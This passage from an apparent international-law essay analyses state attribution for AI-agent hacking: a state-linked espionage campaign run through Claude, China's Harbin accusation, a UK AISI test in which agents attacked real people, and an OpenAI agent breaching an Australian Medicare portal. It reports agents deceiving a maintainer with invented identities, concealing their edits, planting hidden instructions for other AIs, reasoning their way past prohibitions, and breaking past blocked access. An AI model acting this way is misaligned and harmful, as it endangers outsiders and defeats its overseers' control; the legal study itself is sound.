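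Anthropic had good evidence for technical attribution, at least as far as the accounts on its own service. It also publicly named who was behind them, a political step much like the July 2021 statements, except that a company took it. The claim changed as others repeated it. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, wrote about a congressional hearing on the case in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. He described a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party and about 30 American targets, but Anthropic had blamed the state, not the party, and had placed the targets in several countries. Anthropic later became more cautious. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, attributes the campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group.

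Even without that qualification, "state-sponsored" would not settle the legal question, because the ILC Articles do not use the term. It could describe an intelligence officer who carries out the intrusion, a company with a government contract, or a few hackers who get money and encouragement from an official. The officer's acts are attributable to the state and the company's may be, but money and encouragement alone do not make the hackers' acts attributable to it.

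### Working through the Articles

**Article 4** covers state organs of any rank or function. If the GTG-1002 operators were officers of China's Ministry of State Security, a victim state would not need to prove that anybody had ordered the campaign, and it would not matter if the officers had exceeded their authority. A group with no official status can also count as an organ, but only if it depends on the state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument. Chen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a team of officials and private security staff that a government sets up for a cyber emergency and keeps under its full authority.

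**Article 5** covers bodies that are not state organs but that domestic law empowers to use governmental authority. It applies only when the body is acting in its official role and the act is a use of that authority. A security company that a government hires to defend the nation's networks could qualify. So could a company with legal authority to spy for the state by cyber means, an example from the *Tallinn Manual*. Chen and colleagues accept that a contract can grant this authority, so a hacking contractor might fall under Article 5. But the victim would have difficulty proving it, because outsiders seldom see contracts for espionage.

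**Article 8** covers everybody else, if they act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) requires instructions for each operation in which a breach occurs, not just for a group's activities in general, though many lawyers accept that the instructions can leave the method open. An official who tells a hacker to break into a named company and bring back its designs has given an instruction. It is doubtful whether "collect useful technology" would be enough. Direction means continuing guidance that falls short of an order, and lawyers often merge it with control.

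Control has caused the most argument. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that financing, training and supplying the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for their abuses, because the contras could have committed them without American control. The state had to have "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses happened. The ICJ confirmed this test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), about Serbia's responsibility for crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. In 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had held that "overall control" was enough for an organised armed group. Under this looser test, the state must support the group and help to coordinate or plan its activities, but need not control each operation.

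The difference is easiest to see in a hypothetical case where a ministry deals with a private hacking firm, and the firm sends AI agents into a foreign company's network.

| What the victim can prove | Under effective control | Under overall control |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry gives the firm money and software | Not the state's act | Not the state's act |
| It also helps to plan the firm's campaigns for the year | Not the state's act | The state's act, if the firm is organised enough and the test applies to hackers |
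| An official orders the break-in at this company | The state's act, because of the instruction | The state's act, because of the instruction |
| An official directs the break-in throughout and can call it off | The state's act | The state's act |

The tests give different results only in the second row, but much of the state-linked hacking that worries governments probably belongs there. Supporters of overall control argue that states deliberately keep their dealings with hackers informal so that they can benefit without being held responsible. Supporters of effective control reply that a looser test would make states answer for people they do not really command. The Netherlands, Norway, Ireland and Brazil have all endorsed effective control for cyber operations. Chen and colleagues think overall control might one day become a special rule for hacking, but that it is too early to say it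 has. They also point out that many hacker groups are too loosely organised to meet the *Tadić* test anyway.

AI agents make the first two rows more important. When hacking took skilled people, a government that provided only money still depended on the group to find and manage a team. If an agent can do most of a team's work, a government can get dozens of break-ins by providing money for computing and a list of industries that interest it. This support is now worth much more, but under both tests a state that provides only money and tools is not responsible.

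### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Article 8 refers to "a person or group of persons". An agent that plans and carries out a break-in looks a little like a hired hacker, which raises the question of whether the state has to control the agent as it would have to control the hacker. Samuli Haataja, a law lecturer at Griffith University in Australia, considered this in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021). His main answer, like the Australian Army Research Centre's, is that the software is a tool, so the Articles apply to whoever deploys it.

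Haataja also considers the opposite assumption, that software could be a legal person. A committee of the European Parliament suggested in 2016 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", and a state might give its software legal personality in the hope of avoiding blame. Haataja thinks this would fail. The International Law Commission used words such as "entity" loosely enough to include software, and people would always have given the software its goal, so the state behind those people would still have instructed it. He also argues that software can never act outside its instructions, because it cannot act against its programming.

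Treating programming as instruction suits a program that one team writes and launches, and Haataja had in mind systems such as Mayhem, the winner of the 2016 DARPA contest. It does not suit GTG-1002, because Anthropic trained Claude and the operators supplied only the targets, the prompts and the surrounding framework. By that reasoning, Anthropic, an American company, would have instructed the agents to attack its own customers' industries. A better reason to hold the operators responsible is that they chose to direct the model at those victims.

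Treating the agent as a tool also makes it harder for a state to avoid responsibility. Under Article 8, a state is not responsible for acts by private people that go clearly beyond what it asked of them. If the agent counted as a "person", a government could argue that the agent had exceeded its instructions. That argument would not work for a tool, though a government could still make it about the human operators.

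Some lawyers would rather avoid the question of what an agent is. According to *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026), international law relies increasingly on effects, causation and foreseeability to keep states accountable when AI is involved. One would first ask whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and then whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. This approach helps with harm that agents do on their own initiative, but it cannot replace attribution, because it assumes that some of the conduct was the state's. In the GTG-1002 case, the operators clearly caused the break-ins, and the dispute is over whether they were acting for China.

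### What the approvals prove

In an ordinary hacking case, investigators infer what the hackers intended from the traces they leave behind. Here the operators typed their orders into a company's service, named the targets, and gave their approval at the points where the operation became more serious. The *Tallinn Manual* interprets effective control as the power to make the parts of an operation happen and to stop them once they have begun. The GTG-1002 operators could do both, even if they used that power for only a few minutes at a time. A lawyer would therefore have little trouble showing that the operators instructed the agents, which would be necessary only if the agents were treated as persons rather than tools.

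None of these records shows the order that matters for Article 8, one from an official to the operators. Anthropic reported evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term use, which is consistent with a large organisation being behind the campaign. However, a criminal group can also sell access, and Anthropic did not name the teams. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company had not disclosed which 30 organisations the hackers had targeted or how it had identified the hackers, though it claimed "high confidence" in the identification.

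Anthropic may have had good reasons for keeping its evidence secret, since publishing it could have helped the next group hide. It also isn't obvious that the company gained from the accusation, which meant admitting that its product had been used to hack governments. But a government that wants to rely on the claim needs to see the evidence for it. Australia, for example, states in its national position, as collected by the CCDCOE, that it relies on its own law enforcement and intelligence agencies and on consultation with partners, so it would have to follow up a company's report with its own inquiries.

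### How much proof a state needs

The ILC left questions of evidence out of its Articles altogether. International courts have no uniform standard either. Chen and colleagues list four that lawyers use, from strongest to weakest:

- beyond reasonable doubt, the standard of criminal trials
- clear and convincing evidence, which makes the claim highly probable
- a preponderance of evidence, which makes it more likely than not
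- prima facie evidence, which is enough unless the other side rebuts it

For exceptionally grave accusations, such as genocide, the ICJ has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence, a standard near the top of this list. The list does not include "high confidence", a phrase that intelligence agencies use to grade their own judgements and that has no fixed legal equivalent.

Most hacking accusations never reach a court, so a government normally decides for itself whether it has enough evidence. The prevailing view is that a more severe response should require stronger proof. In the joint paper, the European contributors hold that there is no set standard outside a courtroom, but that a state acts at its own risk, since a countermeasure against the wrong government is itself unlawful. The Chinese contributors think that a state must meet some threshold before it acts, and admit that nobody can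 yet define it. Governments are no more precise. Germany wants a "sufficient level of confidence" and the Czech Republic a "sufficient degree of certainty". Estonia says the certainty should be reasonable, not absolute, and Brazil insists that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard.

A state whose ministry GTG-1002 had entered could have expelled Chinese diplomats based on Anthropic's attribution alone, because expulsion is lawful without proof of wrongdoing. To suspend a treaty obligation towards China as a countermeasure, that state would need evidence connecting the operators to the Chinese state. It would also have to show that the spying broke a rule of international law, which is often hard.

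Some writers have proposed reversing the burden, so that the state whose territory or equipment the hackers used would have to prove its innocence. Chen and colleagues find no basis for this in existing law. The accuser still has to make the case, which can lead it to break into machines abroad for evidence, perhaps violating sovereignty. The European authors think a government may still rely on what it finds, while answering separately for the intrusion. The Chinese authors think good faith normally rules such evidence out, and that a response based on it should not count as lawful. This dispute largely doesn't arise with an AI provider's logs, because the company already has them and can hand them over.

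### China's accusation over the Asian Winter Games

Seven months before Anthropic's report, China accused the United States of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, held in Harbin in February 2025. Chinese investigators said the campaign had used AI. On 3 April a Chinese government centre for computer viruses reported 270,167 attacks from abroad on the Games' systems between 26 January and 14 February, according to *Cyberattacks on Games traced to US* (Li, 2025). At that day's foreign ministry briefing, a Chinese reporter described a link to the US government as "highly suspected" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Concerning Cyber Attacks from Abroad*, 2025).

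Twelve days later, Chinese officials had gone from voicing suspicion to accusing the United States directly. Harbin's police offered a reward for three people they named as operatives of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that "the U.S. government launched cyber attacks" on the Games and on critical infrastructure in the province, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Issuing Warrants for U.S. Agents* (2025). The American embassy in Beijing did not immediately reply to reporters' questions, Fortune (2025) noted.

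This claim is legally much simpler than the one about GTG-1002. The NSA is an organ of the United States, so if its staff did the hacking, Article 4 applies and there is no need to show that the state controlled them. The claim then depends on whether the police correctly identified the hackers, and there is little published evidence that they did.

In *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*, Yuan (2025) wrote that 63.24 per cent of the traced attacks came from the United States. The report also listed address ranges belonging to the University of California and Virginia Tech, which the investigators said had taken part. But the police also said that the NSA had hidden itself by buying addresses in various countries and renting servers in Europe and Asia. An agency that did this would be unlikely to leave most of its traffic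 on American addresses. A university address might equally belong to a hacked machine or a research project that scans the internet.

The investigators also suspected the United States when attacks came from addresses in other countries. In a Chinese newspaper report, *哈尔滨公安通缉3名美国特工* (2025) ("Harbin police seek three American agents"), an engineer at the virus centre said that attacks from the Netherlands might really be American, because US agencies often work through Dutch machines. On this reasoning, both American and Dutch addresses count against the United States, so the addresses have little value as proof. UN experts had already agreed in 2015 that an attack's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. In the joint paper on attribution, the Chinese authors cite that passage themselves.

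The claim about AI came from 360 Security Technology, a Chinese company that helped with the investigation. The foreign ministry's statement does not mention AI. Bian Liang, who led the company's team of more than 100 investigators, said in the newspaper report that AI had clearly written some of the attack code and produced new code automatically during the attacks. The investigators concluded from this that attackers could make large numbers of "digital hackers" to probe many targets at once. *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025) reports that the company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, described the attackers as using large models and AI agents to design plans, generate tools and launch indiscriminate attacks.

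A model may well have written the code, but a person who asks a chatbot for a script and runs it also leaves AI-written code. The code therefore doesn't prove that agents chose targets or planned anything. Anthropic was better placed to judge this because it could watch the agents work. Neither accuser published enough for an outsider to check the link between the hackers and a government.

### When no company holds the logs

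Working hours can reveal something about the people behind an attack. According to the Chinese newspaper report, cyber security experts have noticed that most attackers tend to be inactive at weekends and on Western holidays such as Christmas, which suggests that hacking is their job. This evidence is weaker when agents do the work, because they can run all night and through Christmas. In the GTG-1002 case, the times of human approvals would still show when somebody was working, but only Anthropic could see them.

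Anthropic could see them because the operators used its service. An attacker can instead download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on private machines. The attackers in Britain's warning of November 2026 were already using such models. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) argued that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it happened on a platform that the company's staff were monitoring for abuse, and that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or older methods.

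When attackers run an open-weight model, no provider can ban their account or warn the victims, and the prompts and approvals exist only on the attackers' machines. A victim sees the incoming traffic and whatever files the intruders leave, which is roughly what the Harbin investigators had. This hinders fact-finding more than it weakens the legal rule. If the agent is a tool, nobody has to prove what its operators typed, but investigators still have to find the operators without the account records, which were the best place to start.

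A provider's records can also be misleading. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a lone French-speaking activist who carried out attacks for a month using only stolen access keys, so the activity appeared under the names of the keys' owners. A government that relied on the account name alone would have accused one of those owners.

The quality of an operation is also a poorer guide to who is behind it than it used to be. Anthropic had described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, which suggests a state. Ten months later it wrote that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is responsible, since individuals with AI agents now sustain campaigns that recently needed many skilled people. Earlier intelligence can partly make up for this. Anthropic linked a Russian-speaking operator who spied on Ukrainian officials and drone makers to Midnight Blizzard,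 a group that the United States and Britain had already identified as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. If that link is correct, Article 4 covers the case. Nobody had publicly identified GTG-1002 as part of a state agency in the same way.

Another group in the report, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, shows how little use the Articles are without such groundwork. Its operators targeted about fifty organisations and scouted foreign government networks. They also ran thirteen agents that collected public military and government material matching the priorities of Chinese intelligence. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job at a security company, and the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. They may have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or practising. Sharing a state's interests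 does not satisfy Article 8, so without evidence of an instruction their acts cannot be attributed to China. Anthropic could identify them because they had used its models. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, each target would have seen some hostile traffic and had no reason to suspect students.

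## The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 test: a state's agents exceed their instructions

In a July 2026 case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running AI agents when some of them tried to deceive and attack people who had nothing to do with the test. The agents were clearly AISI's, but no official had asked them to do this. In the GTG-1002 case, by contrast, the operators clearly wanted the break-ins, and the dispute was over whether they worked for China.

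### What the agents did

AISI was measuring how well the models could hack. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, a common exercise called "capture the flag". According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran 122 attempts with seven models. They gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to learn what a capable attacker could do.

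On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff discovered that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. They stopped every run within about an hour. They then reviewed the records and found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, taking 19 actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

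In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into publicly used software. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reported that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

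Agents also sent people messages and files, some of them harmful, to get the recipients or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. They left hidden instructions where other AI systems might read them. One agent posted public offers to cooperate with any other agent working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases people's alertness had narrowly prevented it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI contacted those affected and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left.

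AISI hadn't told the agents to deceive anyone, but it hadn't forbidden deception either, since it had thought such instructions might be unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, staff had also set up the task wrongly, giving the agent reason to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. Agents did the same in other runs with correct instructions, so the setup errors don't fully explain the behaviour.

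### The October investigation

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI's researchers tested whether better information would have stopped it (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They went back to a point just before the agent submitted the malicious code, when it was about to continue from a summary of earlier work. They added facts to the summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real, then let the model continue in a simulation with no outside connection.

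After about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An operator would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where it might be more effective, but the result is still evidence that written prohibitions are unreliable.

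Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported continuing the attack, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". Five of the six other models in the experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

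The researchers then put eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Two models never did. These rates are hard to apply to real operations. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning made-up results. The newer Claude models rarely or never attacked, but they often suspected that somebody was testing their behaviour, so they may be better behaved or only better at recognising a test.

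### Whether Article 7 is needed

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). That makes it a state organ under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, even though it does research rather than spying. Its status doesn't change because American companies made the models.

Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ remains the state's even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity. The classic case is Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman living in Mexico. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from him, and when he didn't pay, they took him to a barracks and shot him. An arbitral commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their position to commit the crime.

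The agents differ from those officers because Article 7 is about an organ, person or entity that holds governmental authority, and software is none of these. Article 7 can cover AISI's employees, but they do not seem to have exceeded their authority, because open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests and the developers had agreed to let AISI switch off the filters. If an employee had connected the agents to the internet against orders, the act would still have counted as Britain's under Article 7.

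If there is no such employee, Article 4 is enough to attribute the act to the state. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, reach this conclusion for a military command that uses an autonomous system, and add that it does not matter who or what carried out the act. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, similarly argues that a military unit's operation is attributable to its state whether or not the unit could have anticipated what the software would do.

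Bérénice Boutin of the Asser Institute in The Hague sets a stricter test in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. She argues that states act only through human beings, so a state cannot be responsible for harm unless a human act or omission helped to cause it. In her view, as a machine works more independently, the operator's conduct matters less and the conduct of the people who decided to use it matters more. This test could be difficult to meet when a system behaves in ways nobody influenced. Several acts and omissions by AISI's staff would meet it. They launched the agents, opened the connection, turned off the filters, wrote the faulty prompts and had no real-time monitoring of the runs.

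Boutin also considers a future AI so independent that lawyers treat it as an agent of the state in its own right. Article 8, on people who act on a state's instructions, might then cover it, and Article 7 might deal with its disobedience. She dislikes the idea because it would support giving machines legal personality. It would also let states again use the excuse that an agent had exceeded its instructions, since Article 7 does not extend to private people covered by Article 8.

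### Intent in sovereignty and intervention

A wrongful act also requires a breach, and the Commission's commentary on the Articles, which Schmitt quotes, gives no general answer on whether a breach requires fault. The answer depends on the rule. Genocide requires intent because the treaty defines it that way. If a rule's wording does not mention intent, lawyers have to work out whether it is implied.

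According to Schmitt, a state can breach the sovereignty rule without intending to cause damage. He gives the example of a state that uses autonomous software to map a foreign network. The state wants only information, which it may generally collect, but the software unexpectedly damages the system. Schmitt considers this a breach even if nobody could have foreseen the damage. He reasons that states owe reparation only for wrongful acts, so if accidents were not wrongful, the victim would have to pay for somebody else's mistake. He thinks this argument becomes stronger as states control their operations less.

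States react similarly to other kinds of accident. In March 2022 India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake, blamed a technical malfunction and called the incident deeply regrettable. Pakistan protested that the missile had violated its airspace.

Prohibited intervention is different because it consists of coercion, and Schmitt argues that a state cannot coerce another without trying to. He imagines a ransomware attack that paralyses a country's only international port. The attacking state is intervening if it wants to force the country to ship goods through the attacker's own network, but not if it only wants the ransom.

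In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem describes a scenario in which a model that a state uses to defend itself mounts an operation against another state without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. She asks whether the obligations protecting sovereignty contain any element of intent. The recent incidents she lists all involve agents run by private companies, such as the OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website. AISI's case is closer to her scenario in that a state was running the agents, but their known victims were private.

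Van Benthem starts from the *Tallinn Manual*, whose commentary on Rule 4 gives two ways to violate sovereignty. A state can infringe another's territorial integrity, or interfere with or usurp functions that only governments perform. In Schmitt's reading, the first depends on effects in the victim's territory and the second on whether the interference happened. A state could plausibly interfere with an election by accident, but accidental usurpation is harder to imagine, because it means doing the other government's job, for instance by policing its territory, and somebody normally has to decide to do that.

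Marko Milanovic, whom Schmitt cites, points out that human rights law and the law of war sometimes excuse a state that made an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts. Schmitt would not extend this excuse to violations of sovereignty. Even if other lawyers did, Mythos 5's statements that the maintainer was simulated would not help Britain. If the agent is a tool, the relevant mistake is that of the officials, who expected the agents to stay within the exercise.

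### The July incident under these rules

No state has publicly alleged that Britain broke international law, and the case would be difficult to make. AISI has not said in its published summary which countries the affected people live in, and it may not know, since a GitHub account need not show its owner's location. A breach of sovereignty must be a breach of a particular state's sovereignty, so no state can claim one until someone locates a victim.

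Germany and the United States both require some harm on their territory. If the maintainer lived in either country, there would have been none, because the maintainer refused the code. France and the African Union regard unauthorised entry as enough, but the most serious actions that AISI describes were messages, posts and proposed changes, which anyone can send through public services. The complaining state would have to show that an agent had entered a system. France might have an easier case, because its published position also covers "any effects produced on French territory by digital means" by an organ of another state. If somebody in Lyon opened a malicious file in a sealed environment, that would arguably be an effect, though a very small one on which to base a court case.

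The other ground also fails, because maintaining open-source software is not exclusively a government function, and the agents' pressure on a programmer falls well short of coercing a state.

Britain would have a more general answer, since it does not accept that sovereignty is a rule that a state can break. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off in which a state that rejects the rule keeps more freedom for its own operations abroad but gives up some protection at home. Britain presumably took this position with its intelligence services in mind, but it also covers accidents by its researchers.

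### Does intent still matter?

Some writers think the law is coming to depend less on intent and more on effects and foreseeability. Nuno Marques, whose International Law Blog article is mentioned in the discussion of attribution, relies mainly on the law on force, where the test is an operation's consequences.

Marques thinks AI will speed up the change, because nobody may be able to reconstruct why a model did what it did. A state that deploys an agent without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision should therefore answer for harm that follows from predictable behaviour. He sees the spread of Stuxnet beyond its target as an early example of such a foreseeable risk.

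This seems a fair description of the law on force, but it does not apply well to the rules most relevant here. If effects were enough for intervention, any software fault that paralysed a foreign ministry would count as coercion, and the rule would lose the element that distinguishes it from the rule on sovereignty. The ILC chose not to adopt a general standard of fault or foreseeability.

In sovereignty cases, a foreseeability test would be more lenient toward the state that caused the harm. In Schmitt's view, that state is responsible even for damage nobody could have predicted. Under Marques's test, it could reply that the damage was unforeseeable, and the victim would have to argue about what engineers in another country should have known.

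The argument from opacity also proves less than it seems to. The intent that matters for intervention is that of the officials who use the model, and it appears in their prompts, settings and internal messages. Despite the uncertainty about Mythos 5's inner workings, AISI's records show that the officials wanted to measure what the models could do.

Foreseeability is more useful for deciding how far a state's liability extends after a breach. If an agent's malicious code had got into the project and thousands of companies had installed it, somebody would have to decide which of their losses Britain had to compensate. Companies that install a widely used program are foreseeable victims, but a firm that went bankrupt because its supplier's supplier had installed it might not be.

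### Force majeure and the open connection

If a state did prove a breach, Britain might plead force majeure under Article 23. Force majeure excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to keep its obligation, as when a storm blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace. The state loses the excuse if the situation is due to its own conduct or if it accepted the risk.

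Britain's best argument would be that it did not foresee agents using the internet against real people. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated this, and that other testers commonly used the same set-up. The Commission's commentary leaves some room for a state that helped to cause the problem in good faith, through conduct it would change with hindsight.

The actions were not a complete surprise, however. On 21 July, four days before the first of the 19 actions, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. This was a limited warning, because a model can cheat by finding the answer somewhere it shouldn't look, without hurting anybody outside the test. Anthropic also said, about separate incidents in its own tests, that it had described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier documents on its models.

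Even an unforeseen event would not be enough. AISI controlled the connection, as it showed by ending every run within an hour. It was also possible to keep the agents away from strangers, because AISI already restricted network access in all its other evaluations. AISI wrote that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved, which a lawyer for the other side would call accepting the risk.

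The plea might work if AISI had sealed the test network and an outsider had secretly opened it. It would be even weaker for a state that repeated the test today. At the July rate of nine runs in 43, ten more runs of Mythos 5 under the same conditions would have roughly a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one further incident. This assumes that the runs do not affect one another, which was not quite true in July, since later agents reused what an earlier one had left. The July rate is also far above the rate of about one in 23,500 that Anthropic found in its own tests, so the set-up evidently matters a great deal. AISI has since announced tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent as it works.

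### If the victim had been a foreign ministry

Suppose instead that an agent, looking for a route to the protected data, had got into a server in state B's capital that belonged to B's foreign ministry. In one version the agent only copies files, and in the other it disables the server for two days, so B's embassies cannot receive instructions until technicians rebuild it.

| Rule | The July incident | Agent copies the ministry's files | Agent disables the server |
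|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty is not a separate rule (Britain) | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Territory, with harm required | No breach, as nobody found harm | No breach | Disputed for a two-day outage; clearer if the damage is permanent |
| Territory, with unauthorised entry enough | Doubtful | Breach | Breach |
| Interference with governmental functions | No breach, as the victims were private | No breach while the ministry works normally | Breach |
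| Prohibited intervention | No breach | No breach | No breach |

Attribution does not change, because AISI is the same organ whoever its agents attack. But B can now rely on the second ground in the *Tallinn Manual*, which requires no damage. The Manual's commentary includes the effective conduct of diplomacy among the functions that other states must not disrupt. B would not have to argue that a two-day outage is serious enough, which could be difficult because Schmitt describes the prevailing view as requiring a permanent loss of function or a physical repair.

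The server's location could complicate the claim. Many governments keep data in other countries, and Schmitt's example is Estonian government data in Luxembourg. If an intruder disabled a server holding that data, Luxembourg could complain about effects on its territory, but it is unsettled whether Estonia could complain about interference with its functions.

Britain would still deny that the sovereignty rule exists. B might do better with the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which Britain has ratified. It makes an embassy's archives and documents inviolable wherever they are, and the host state must respect this. If the server held files belonging to B's embassy in London, B could rely on a treaty obligation whose wording mentions neither harm nor intent. B would still have to persuade Britain that the treaty covers a break-in that no official ordered.

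Neither version would be an intervention, because AISI's staff wanted a measurement and not a change in B's policy. That could change if officials in London noticed on the first day that B's diplomats were cut off during trade talks, and let the agent keep running for that reason. From then on they would be using the outage to limit B's choices, and B could argue that they intended to coerce it.

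B's technicians would see none of this background. They would find that somebody using a British government machine had entered the foreign ministry, perhaps under false identities, and London would tell them that it had been a test. That could be true, but a state that had ordered the intrusion could say the same. B could claim a breach of sovereignty without disproving the explanation. To claim intervention, it would need evidence of what officials had wanted, such as their prompts and messages, and Britain would hold most of these.

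## OpenAI's agents in Australian government systems: what a state owes for its companies

In June 2026 an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government data portal. As with AISI's agents a month later, nobody had told it to attack anyone. AISI is part of the British state, but OpenAI is a private company, and the United States is not responsible for everything that private companies do from its territory. If the United States owed Australia anything, it was for its own failure to prevent or stop the break-in, or to give warning of it.

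### From the break-in to the parliamentary hearing

OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines. It ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

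After the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, it found a way to make the server run its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told ABC News that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records (*'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026).

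| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Canberra) | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the Medicare break-in while reviewing past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a flaw |
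| 23 September (24 September in Canberra) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the break-in in New York |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

According to Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026), OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in and another 30 to tell Australia. He found it shocking that OpenAI sent the notice to a public inbox, because the company had staff and registered lobbyists in Australia who knew how to reach ministers' offices. Nobody at Services Australia looked at the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

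OpenAI said it had delayed warning Australia because it wanted to give a full account. Kwon told the hearing that the company should have warned Australia sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents had also got into systems of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed access to data on at least five federal and state websites, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth.

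OpenAI's agents did not single out Australia. Over the summer they also tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because the Hugging Face hack had prompted it to review old tests, and it confirmed that hack five days after Hugging Face had made it public. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents.

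### Why the break-in was not an American act

OpenAI is not a state organ, and nobody has suggested that American law gives it governmental authority or that an official instructed it to enter the portal. That rules out Articles 4, 5 and 8 of the ILC Articles. That leaves only Article 11, which covers private conduct that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own.

The leading case began on 4 November 1979, when Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ found in 1980 that the seizure was not at first Iran's act, because no state body had ordered it. It became Iran's act when Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided that the occupation should continue, and Iranian authorities acted on that decision. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, general approval is not enough, and a government has to identify the conduct and make it its own.

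There is no sign that Washington adopted the break-in at the Medicare portal as its own, and OpenAI's agents had been probing US agencies too. Silence about a company's conduct is not adoption. Washington might come close to adoption if it defended the break-in and ordered OpenAI to keep the stolen files for official use.

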